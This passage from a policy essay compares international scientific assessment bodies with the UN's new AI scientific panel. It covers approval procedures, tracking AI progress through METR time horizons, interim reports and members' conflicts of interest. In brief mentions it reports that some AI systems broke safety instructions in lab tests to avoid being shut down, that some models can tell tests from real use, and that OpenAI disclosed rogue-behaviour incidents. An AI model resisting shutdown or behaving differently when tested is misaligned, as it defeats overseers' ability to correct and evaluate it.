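The founders of IPBES, the biodiversity platform, copied much of the climate panel's procedure. Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters, according to IPBES's guide to producing assessments. They can also send written comments between eight and two weeks before the approval session. Authors use the comments to prepare but do not revise the draft, so everyone already knows the text's problems when governments start negotiating.

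IPBES assessments take about three years, Oweke writes, while IPCC cycles take six or seven. The comparison is a little unfair because an IPCC cycle includes several reports, but IPBES also saves time by taking on single topics. Its first single-topic assessment, on pollinators such as bees, reached governments in February 2016, and by the end of that year a group of them had formed a coalition to protect pollinators. The report's manageable subject gave ministries something they could act on, and they still approved every line of its summary.

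For fairness, IPBES also draws the 25 experts who oversee its assessments equally from the UN's five regions. Authors use Indigenous and local knowledge as well as journal articles. This widens the evidence but makes the authors' job harder, because they must compare sources that follow different standards of proof.

### The ozone panels and the engineers

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, ties expert assessment directly to its members' decisions. Under Article 6, governments must reassess the treaty's controls at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each reassessment, they convene expert panels, which have a year to report.

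Governments decide what the panels should examine but do not approve the findings line by line. They bargain afterwards, over what to change in the treaty. They can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and the new schedule binds every member without further ratification. The experts therefore know that their work will go to a meeting that can act on it.

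One of the panels, on technology and economics, judges which substitutes will work. Many of its members have been engineers from companies that used the chemicals, including electronics manufacturers that cleaned circuit boards with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). They had tried the alternatives in their own factories, so they could recognise when a chemical producer exaggerated the difficulty of switching. But their employers had a commercial interest in the panel's conclusions, and an AI panel with industry members would face the same risk.

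In 1989 the first technology panel concluded that countries could cut their use of the five controlled CFCs by more than 95 per cent by 2000. Governments agreed the following year to phase the chemicals out completely by then. In 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

The problem was also easier to solve than climate change. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from the substitutes. Consumers did not have to give up refrigerators. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 made the danger vivid. From 1990, a fund helped developing countries pay for the change.

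Methyl bromide helps separate the effect of the design from that of the problem. A committee of the same panel assessed alternatives to this gas, which farmers use to kill pests in soil. Rich countries were supposed to stop most uses by 2005, but strawberry growers and others argued that no substitute suited them, and governments granted exemptions to the United States for more than a decade. The procedure was the same as for CFCs, but the substitutes were less convenient and the users resisted harder.

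This suggests that the CFC phase-out was fast in large part because of the nature of the problem. The Montreal Protocol's design still helped with methyl bromide, because experts examined each request for an exemption and the permitted amounts shrank over time. Governments could therefore regularly reconsider whether an exemption was still justified.

AI has no equivalent treaty to amend and no single product to replace, but a panel could still do work like the engineers' by asking people who use AI which safeguards work, in which settings and at what cost. Hospitals and banks that buy AI systems are much like the electronics manufacturers, because they suffer when a safeguard fails and usually don't make their money from selling the model.

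### Two assessments of AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, leads both international assessments of AI. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. He also co-chairs the UN Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The *International AI Safety Report* covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and ways to manage those risks. About 100 experts contributed to each edition. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, both shortly before an international AI summit.

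Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers for the 2025 edition. The advisers give only technical feedback, and the chair and writers decide what to do with it, so a government can point out mistakes but cannot veto the text.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report recorded agreement that capabilities had advanced quickly, but disagreement among experts about how likely people were to lose control of AI and how soon it could happen. The 2026 edition warned that tests before release had become less reliable, partly because some models could tell a test from real use. It also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

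The UN Panel has a wider remit. Its members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. They first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva.

In this report of nearly 60 pages, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers seven areas, from technical progress, the economy and security to human rights, culture and child safety. The UN's introduction to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* gives its central warning as the inability of current safeguards to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Several other findings bear on the Dialogue's work:

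- More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption in poorer regions lags far behind.
- The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent.
- Nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
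- Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models.
- Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": by the time they have clear evidence of a harm, it may be too late to prevent it.

Bengio and his co-authors had already described an evidence dilemma in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker confirmation than if independent groups had reached the same view.

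Governments did not approve the Panel's report. The members say that they had full discretion over its content and that it does not represent the views of the UN or any government. They describe the report as a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point.

That phrase has drawn criticism. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that 40 experts from different fields must have disagreed, and that the Panel played this down even though its task includes documenting disagreement. They note that the Panel has not explained how it chose its topics, weighed evidence or handled minority views. They also find it inconsistent for the Panel to warn about AI developers testing their own products while relying heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that first proposed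 the Panel, so she is not hostile to the idea.

Most of these complaints concern credibility, and the Panel could answer them without involving governments. It could publish its method and attach a level of confidence to each main finding, as IPCC authors do. The glacier case also supports publishing review comments. Outsiders could find out exactly what went wrong in 2007 because the IPCC had kept every comment and reply.

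Four months was very little time for this sort of care, and the members presented the report as preliminary. Oweke points out a longer-term difficulty, which is that the General Assembly never said who should write the Panel's detailed rules. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member governments writes them. The Panel can write the rules itself, but some governments may then regard them as less legitimate.

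The co-chairs' public statements also risk being seen as advocacy. At the launch, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Ressa warned humanity would fail to realise AI's benefits on its present path. Neither recommended a particular policy, so both arguably kept to the Panel's mandate. But governments that dislike a finding will look for lapses into advocacy, which the 2010 reviewers told the climate panel "can only hurt IPCC's credibility".

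### What AI panels gain and lose without approval

The assessments differ most in how much say governments have over the final wording:

| Assessment | Who sets the questions | Governments' control of the text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments approve an outline | They approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters | Almost five years for the 2021 science report |
| IPBES | Governments choose the topics | They approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters | About three years |
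| Ozone panels | The treaty and its members | None over the findings | At least every four years |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments set a broad remit, and the experts fill it in | Nominated advisers give technical feedback | About a year |
| UN Panel | The General Assembly set a broad remit, and the Panel fills it in | None | Four months for the first report, then yearly |

Skipping approval saves less time than these figures suggest. The IPCC took three months to collect governments' final comments and approve its 2021 summary, a small part of the almost five years the whole process took. The AI assessments are faster mainly because they are shorter, go through less review and don't begin with a year of negotiation over an outline.

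Three months, however, is a quarter of the cycle for an annual report, and AI could change noticeably while delegates negotiate the wording. Approval also requires a meeting, which may end without agreement. The Panel has to deliver its next report in time for the Dialogue in May 2027, and a deadlock like the IPCC's could leave governments in New York without a report to discuss.

Independence also lets the Panel be blunt. It named the two countries that hold most of the computing power and said that their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. If delegates had needed to approve that passage, they might have asked for a vaguer one, as delegates did with the emissions figures in 2014.

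The drawback is that no government has to stand by the Panel's report, so an AI minister can reply that it represents only its members' views. A delegation that has approved a summary, by contrast, finds it awkward to dispute the same facts in a negotiation. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors used their reports to push back against countries' claims during the first global stocktake.

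Something like this may already have happened in Geneva, where the Panel presented its warning about safeguards to the Dialogue, but the co-chairs' list of agreed points did not clearly reflect it. Requiring governments to approve the report might have forced them to engage with the warning, but it might equally have let them remove it.

Governments that approve an assessment may still decline to endorse it later. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on global warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would only take note of it.

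The developing countries' bloc may feel the lack of ownership most. Oweke recalls that during the negotiations on the Panel, the bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the Panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Developing countries have few other ways to shape the evidence because most of the laboratories, computers and published research are elsewhere.

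Governments could have more influence without a veto over the findings. Before each report, they could send the Panel questions, and the Panel could publish which ones it would take up and why. They could then comment in writing on a late draft, and the Panel could publish the comments and its answers alongside the report. The IPCC allows seven weeks for final comments on a summary, but four might be enough for a much shorter report. These comments could catch errors like the glacier claim that India objected to. Small governments would need help to take part, or the comments would come mainly from states with large science ministries.

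Formal acceptance could come in a separate text, as it does under the ozone treaty. Governments could use the common understandings due in 2027 to list the Panel's findings that they all accept. They would probably choose findings they were comfortable with, but the full report would already be public, so anyone could see which findings were missing and ask why. A failure to agree on the list would not delay the report.

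## Tracking the technology between assessments

Governments that wait a year for the Panel's next report will be using evidence about AI systems that companies have since replaced. How far behind they fall depends on how fast the technology changes and how old the evidence was when the report came out.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a measure that helps estimate the gap. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then gives models the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

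If the time horizon keeps doubling every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months:

| Age of the evidence | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 15 months | 18-fold | 4.4-fold |

The last row applies to a yearly report with an evidence cutoff three months before publication. Its newest evidence is three months old when the report appears and 15 months old just before the next one. At the faster rate, the current figure would by then be 18 times the one in the report.

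Publishing more often helps only if preparation is also quick. If a quarterly bulletin takes one month to prepare, its evidence is never more than four months old, and growth in that time is at most about 2.2-fold. If review and approval took six months, the evidence would be up to nine months old, and growth could reach 5.7-fold.

The Panel's first report is already out of date in places. Published on 1 July 2026, it gave a doubling time of roughly four to seven months, but by 20 November METR's estimate was outside that range. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to the public on 9 July, eight days after the report came out (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

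### What the time horizon leaves out

A time horizon of two hours does not mean a model can work alone for two hours or do everything a person can do in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

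METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score most of the answers. Ordinary jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that are harder to judge. METR found that models did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

The November update included some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. A Panel that tracked only the time horizon could therefore overstate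 progress in teaching or social work.

A tenfold rise in a model's time horizon does not make it ten times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length at any one time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low.

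The strongest models are the hardest to measure, because METR has few tasks long enough to test their limits. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that METR estimated one model's time horizon in early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on them.

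Extrapolating the trend is riskier still. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too conservative.

Other forecasters may instead be overestimating what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times that recorded at OpenAI and 41 times that recorded at Google. Some of that gap is expected, because the companies' work is messier than METR's tasks. But governments mostly want to know what AI does in real workplaces, so the Panel should report both kinds of figure.

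The formula stops making sense over long periods because it predicts horizons too long to measure by timing a person. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months for five years, it would grow by a factor of about 100,000, from 27 hours to more than a thousand years of one person's full-time work.

The case for interim reports on capabilities holds even if the 3.6-month figure is wrong, because at the slower rate the measure still more than triples in a year. Subjects that change slowly, such as gaps in skills between countries, can wait for the annual edition.

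### Synthetic biology: one cycle of horizon scanning

Governments have tried to follow other fast-moving fields through horizon scanning, a regular, organised search for early signs of technical developments that may matter later. The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty almost every country has joined, tried it for synthetic biology, which involves redesigning organisms or building biological parts that don't exist in nature.

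The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed in 2018 that synthetic biology needed regular scanning, but they did not set up a process until December 2022, when they adopted Decision 15/31 in Montreal. The process had four stages: gathering information, organising it, assessing it and reporting the results. The convention's secretariat collected information from governments, outside organisations and researchers. A multidisciplinary group of experts then sorted it and picked topics for closer study.

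The experts' topics included vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals, and gene drives, which push a genetic change through a wild population faster than normal inheritance would. The experts also picked the use of AI in biological design and the unequal participation of developing countries in the field.

The experts' results went to the convention's scientific advisory body, where government delegates negotiate recommendations, and then to the full conference, which meets about every two years. A development that appeared just after the experts finished could therefore go years without being considered.

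The mandate covered only one period between conferences, so governments soon had to decide whether to renew it. Supporters argued that countries with few specialists needed early notice of organisms that might cross their borders. Critics objected to the cost, saw overlap with the convention's existing work on biosafety, and thought the experts paid too much attention to possible harms. Many developing countries cared more about access to the technology than about monitoring it.

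Governments had taken four years to agree to scan and had completed one cycle by the next conference, in Cali in late 2024. There, they did not renew the process on its original terms and gave more weight to capacity-building and technology transfer.

The trouble arose partly because a place on the experts' list looked like a first step towards regulation. Governments that wanted to promote a technology therefore had reason to contest its listing, however sound the science. A mandate for scanning AI could state that listing a topic creates no presumption that anyone should restrict it. Governments might still be suspicious, but the experts could cite the mandate in response.

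### Biological weapons: reviews without a permanent body

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. It has no large organisation to enforce it and no permanent scientific advisers. Members review relevant science at conferences held about every five years, and at meetings in between that also cover other business. Diplomats hear presentations at these meetings, but nobody is responsible for tracking how the evidence changes from year to year.

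At their review conference in 2022, members agreed to work on a permanent mechanism for reviewing science and technology. They have discussed a body open to every state, a small group of selected experts, or a combination of the two. An open body would let every country take part but would be unwieldy for technical work. A small group would work faster, but most governments would have to depend on other countries' experts. In December 2024 their working group came close to consensus on a package that included a mechanism, but did not reach it.

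Scientists had already held a trial run in February 2024, when the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of science academies, brought together 38 experts from 32 countries in Trieste to act as an imaginary advisory body. They spent two days discussing how AI might affect biological security, first in a general session and then in two smaller groups. According to IAP, they concluded that the convention needed a continuous review of AI trends. They also informally endorsed a joint report.

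The exercise showed that such a group could meet and produce a text quickly. But participants did not try to write recommendations (IAP, 2024), so they avoided the stage where experts and governments are most likely to clash, and no government had to decide what to do with the result.

### Chemical weapons: a standing board with temporary groups

Unlike the biological convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a permanent Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Director-General. The Director-General can also set up a temporary group on one subject without asking member states to negotiate a new institution.

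The OPCW took its first steps on AI quickly. It held a conference with Morocco in Rabat in October 2024, which OPCW (2025) describes as the result of earlier discussions and small projects. On the board's recommendation, the Director-General then created a temporary group on AI, whose mandate began on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). A group on chemical forensics was already at work, and the Director-General encouraged the board not to let AI crowd out other subjects.

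The AI group first met informally in January. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired its first official meeting on 9–11 April, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025). A later meeting took place in Shanghai, although the United States and the European Union were helping to fund the group.

The members split into four subgroups: chemical production; data management; prediction and the combining of data; and training. According to OPCW (2026), one question they considered was "what can be done now that was not possible before". This question is about change since a known date, so it is easier to answer than a general question about whether AI is dangerous.

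The group's final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March. It found that AI already helps chemists plan how to make a substance and predict how toxic it will be. It also raised concerns about automated laboratories that people can operate remotely. These reduce the need for hands-on expertise and could therefore change the signs that inspectors look for.

The standing board made it easy to start the work, but the report still appeared almost 15 months after the group's mandate began. That is long enough for the time horizon to grow more than fourfold even at the slower rate. The group concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient" and recommended continued monitoring.

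But it left open who should do the monitoring. It suggested assessments by OPCW staff, meetings of experts, smaller groups of the board, or some combination. It also did not specify what kind of development should prompt an early report. The OPCW still has an advantage over the AI Dialogue, because its permanent staff can use the advice to change how they train inspectors or process the declarations that states must submit.

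### From a signal to an early report

These bodies divided the work differently, but any system for tracking a technology needs the same five steps, each of which can fail in its own way: choosing indicators, collecting signals, ranking them, deciding when one justifies an early report, and naming someone to respond.

Experts tend to choose indicators that are easy to count. For AI, that would favour scores on software tests over evidence about whether safeguards work in a hospital. A small set of indicators should cover capabilities, safeguards, actual use and harm, and it should stay stable enough to show a trend. When a test needs replacing, the old and new versions should run side by side for a time. Corrections also need a public record, so that governments that acted on the original figures can learn of the change. METR (2026) explained in March that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered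 its results for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

Collecting signals favours people who publish often and in English, so the Panel would need to ask for evidence from places that rarely produce papers, such as consumer agencies and hospitals outside the main AI countries. Even well-resourced testers leave gaps. A METR evaluation takes at least a week or two, and in spring 2026 METR's list of recent models without a time-horizon estimate included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

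It would also have to trace each report to its origin. Newsroom America's account of the November results summarised an article in *MIT Technology Review*, which described METR's work. A careless reviewer could count these as three separate pieces of evidence.

When a group ranks signals by a simple vote, the topics that most members already work on tend to rank highest. A single score also hides whether a topic ranks low because its effects would be small or because the evidence is poor. It is better to give each signal separate scores for how large the effect could be, how soon it might come, how good the evidence is and whether anyone could act on it. A severe but poorly documented risk may then justify a request for research, while a well-documented problem with an available remedy may justify an immediate brief. Publishing the scores would let outsiders challenge them.

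Setting the threshold for an early report is harder, because a threshold can look more precise than the measurement it relies on. If the Panel had promised to report when a model reached 20 hours, it could not have said whether the model with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours had done so. Waiting until the whole interval was above 20 hours could have delayed the report until after the next model came out.

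*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to examine how to connect a capability to the harm it might cause. Engineers who assess nuclear plants break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. This works when they can list most of the ways a plant may fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system. The paper reports no consensus on the best method.

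Between assessments, the Panel can publish a two-page brief about a model on much weaker evidence of harm than a ban would require, because a mistaken brief does little damage if the Panel corrects it openly. Governments would still learn to ignore the warnings if too many were weak, so the Panel should count its false alarms and require stronger evidence if they become common.

Finally, someone has to be responsible for responding to warnings. The biodiversity experts sent their work to bodies that had full agendas and met infrequently, and the Trieste group had no official recipient at all. A warning addressed to "all stakeholders" is unlikely to get a response from any of them. The mandate should name an office to respond, set it a deadline, and allow it to answer that no action is necessary if it gives a reason.

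### Interim reports on AI

Updates to the International AI Safety Report have already come out between full editions. The first "Key Update" was published in October 2025, nine months after the first edition, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio and his lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, explained that AI was changing too quickly for one report a year to keep up. A second update, on managing risks, appeared in November 2025, and the next full edition in February 2026.

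Policymakers waited nine months for the first update and then received three publications in about four months. Updates in April, July and October would have limited the longest gap to about four months and required only one more document.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also narrowed that year's edition to focus on risks from the most advanced systems. They left out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN Panel. A narrower report should be easier to update. The Panel could use the report's findings on advanced systems and spend more of its own time on the omitted subjects.

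The choice of indicator also matters. Bengio and his co-authors reported in February that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Cotra put the leading model's horizon at the start of the same year at about five hours, but that figure is for tasks the model completes half the time, a much looser standard. An interim report that switched between the two measures would make progress look roughly ten times faster or slower than it was.

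The Panel has now started to publish thematic briefs, as the Center on International Cooperation noted in November 2026. Its mandate already lets it choose their subjects and timing, so it doesn't need new powers to issue early reports. But it has no obligation to publish a brief when the evidence changes, and nobody has an obligation to answer one. The Panel could adopt triggers like these, and the Assembly could add the duty to respond in 2027:

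| Trigger | What the Panel would publish | Who would respond |
|---|---|---|
| A main capability indicator has grown fourfold since the last report, and a second source points the same way | A two-page brief within four weeks | The Dialogue's co-chairs would say within a month whether they will put it on the agenda |
| Independent testers defeat a safeguard that the last report described as effective | A correction within two weeks, without details that would help an attacker | National contact points would say whether their regulators rely on the safeguard |
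| A serious incident affects people in several countries | A first notice of what is known, then a fuller account of the cause | The governments concerned would say what they are investigating and when they expect to report |

The first trigger requires fourfold growth because a doubling could result from measurement error and, at METR's latest rate, would prompt a brief every 3.6 months. Fourfold growth at that rate would take about seven months, so the Panel would usually issue one such brief between annual reports. If progress slowed to a doubling every seven months, the annual report would normally come first and no extra brief would be needed.

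The last column is the weak point, because there may be a gap between one pair of co-chairs and the next. Until the Dialogue has permanent staff, the UN office that supports the Panel would have to receive the briefs and follow up on replies.

### Unreleased models and undisclosed incidents

However quickly it works, the Panel can learn little from public sources about unreleased models. Some governments can find out more. Hiscott and her co-authors report that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models over concerns about their cyber capabilities. The UN Panel has no power to make such requests.

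Companies can also give outsiders access voluntarily. Anthropic did this for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Newsroom America describes the main finding as a possible doubling of the pace.

Readers cannot check how METR reached its conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even with the redacted material, the evidence was ambiguous, since much of that material had several plausible interpretations, according to METR.

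The Panel should insist on the same right to disclose redactions in any agreement with a company. Jackson and her co-authors also recommend tiered disclosure, in which a few vetted people see sensitive evidence and wider audiences receive less detail. The Panel would find this hard to arrange directly, because some of its members come from countries that are rivals in AI, and a company or its government may refuse to share security information with all of them.

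More realistically, testers with access could send the Panel their conclusions, their level of confidence and a list of what they had to leave out. The Panel could publish which companies allowed such testing and which declined. It would still be taking some conclusions on trust, and should say which.

Incident data have a similar problem. In late September 2026, OpenAI disclosed nine cases in which its AI systems had behaved in unintended ways, according to Last Week in AI (2026). By mid-October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most of the incidents had therefore happened before governments met in Geneva in July, but OpenAI had not yet disclosed them.

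A faster brief would not have helped, because the delay came before the Panel could have seen the evidence. Only a duty to report, or a promise from companies to report within a set time, would shorten that delay. The voluntary reporting form proposed earlier for a working group on incidents would make reports easier to compare but not bring them in sooner.

The number of published incidents can also mislead. A company that investigates its systems carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither, and a rise in the total may only mean that more companies have started reporting. If the Panel uses incident counts, it should publish them alongside the number of companies reporting, how they define an incident, and the time between each incident and its disclosure.

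## Choosing members, paying for the work and keeping it independent

AI companies hold much of the evidence a scientific panel needs and employ many of the people best able to interpret it. A panel may misjudge the technology without these people, but including them gives it members whose employers stand to gain or lose from its findings. Governments have similar influence through the experts they nominate and the money they give.

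### Three ways to choose experts

Governments can nominate experts, issue an open call for applications, or appoint an outside chair who puts together a team.

A government that has nominated an expert will find it harder to dismiss the report later. In countries with few AI researchers, a ministry may know people whom an international search would miss. But a nominee may depend on the government for a job or a grant, and a ministry can leave out its critics. The IPCC reduces these risks by also taking nominations from other organisations and letting its scientific leaders choose among the nominees.

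An open call reaches more people but shifts the power of selection to whoever screens the applications. The application requirements also filter out candidates, though less visibly. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required applications in English and gave applicants about five weeks to submit them.

Appointing an outside chair is the quickest way to choose members, and governments did this for the *International AI Safety Report*. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, as chair, had authority over the report's scope and chose its writers and senior advisers. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, awarded without competition, for Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Mila could employ researchers and writers who answered to him. A team like this can start work within weeks, but it may share its chair's contacts and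 blind spots.

Such a chair usually holds other posts. Bengio joined the advisory board of a British research programme that later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The government told Parliament that the board has no role in choosing grants, but it did not answer a question about what interests board members had declared. Kahl alleges no wrongdoing, but he worries that each institution may check its own appointment while nobody checks how the appointments interact.

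An outside chair suits a report that a few dozen governments want within a year, but a panel serving all 193 UN members needs a selection process that more of them can accept, even if it takes longer.

### How the UN filled 40 seats

The UN combined an open call with a political appointment. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applicants, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He then proposed 40 people, 19 women and 21 men. The resolution required him to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations and to include no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation.

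The General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also criticised "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen its members, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Changing the selection process would not answer her first objection, but the second has some merit. The UN published its criteria and the final names, but its public account does not explain how reviewers weighed expertise against geography.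 The three UN bodies that helped select the members also now provide the Panel's secretariat. National science academies could do the initial screening next time.

Many governments were satisfied with the result. The Group of 77 (2026) recognised Guterres's efforts to ensure broad geographical representation and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

Ukraine objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a managerial post at the state-owned bank Sberbank. But the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not oppose him without opposing the other 39. A separate vote on each name would have let Ukraine oppose only him, but states might then have excluded candidates as they exclude outside organisations from the cyber talks. A safer method would be to publish a provisional list, take written objections for three weeks,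 and have an ethics committee answer them before the vote.

China, Germany and the United States each reached the limit of two members. But six members who are not American nationals hold posts at American universities, including the members from Senegal, Iran, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. They may know their home countries very well, but the limit on nationality does not stop many members from depending on the same country's research funding. Reserving some seats for people who work in developing countries would address this.

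The limit on affiliations has a similar gap. It stops any one company from taking more than two seats, but 20 companies could in theory fill all 40.

All the members' terms end on 11 February 2029. If the UN General Assembly then appoints 40 new people, they will have to produce that year's report in a hurry, as the first members did in 2026. Replacing a third of the Panel each year would avoid this. The resolution also has no procedure for removing a member or filling a vacancy.

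### Members' ties to AI companies and funders

In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral works at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce.

A broader definition of industry raises the number. Besides Neznamov, the Panel includes Román Orús, a co-founder of the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a Chinese research laboratory. Several of the academics have also co-founded AI businesses. University researchers without a company may still rely on corporate grants, because industry funds much AI research.

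In June 2026, the European Union asked in its *EU Statement* (2026) how the Panel manages conflicts of interest when many of its members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes.

Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, answered at the same meeting by listing continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on access to meetings and documents (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). Members who worry about undue influence raise it with one another.

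Most of these measures keep outsiders away from the Panel's work but do less about members' own conflicts of interest. At the same briefing, Bengio said that members had ranked the working groups they wanted to join and could attend any group's meetings and read its drafts. This access helped the groups avoid duplicating work, but it would also make recusal less effective. A member who stepped aside from a passage about an employer's products could still follow the discussion unless the recusal also covered other groups' meetings and drafts.

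Bengio also described a rule that prevented any single member from blocking the report. Before publication, each member could approve or reject the whole text, and the report would have recorded any rejection at the end. Nobody rejected it. The rule gives less protection against members weakening a finding during drafting. Ressa told governments that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and that contested findings had needed the most negotiation.

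In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in an investigation for the British outlet Byline Times that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, summarizes the UN's response.

A conflict of interest means only that someone's judgement could be swayed, and the resolution required candidates to disclose any conflicts. A tie to a donor is also less direct than a salary, and its influence is harder to predict. Someone who invested early in an AI company might want it to prosper, or might now favour stricter rules for the whole industry.

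How the UN handles the conflicts it knows about matters more. Kahl reports, as an example of good practice, that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies, including recusal, where necessary. But when Tucker and colleagues examined the Panel's safeguards in July, they found no publicly available declarations from individual members. Outsiders therefore have to trust that the UN asked the right questions and that members have kept to the remedies.

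### Whether company employees should have seats

People who build AI systems know which published results are hard to reproduce, which tests are easy to game and which safeguards fail in practice. Little of this appears in journals, so a panel without such people may accept a company's public claims too readily. Excluding them could also leave the Panel with fewer experts from poorer regions if companies run some of the best-equipped laboratories there.

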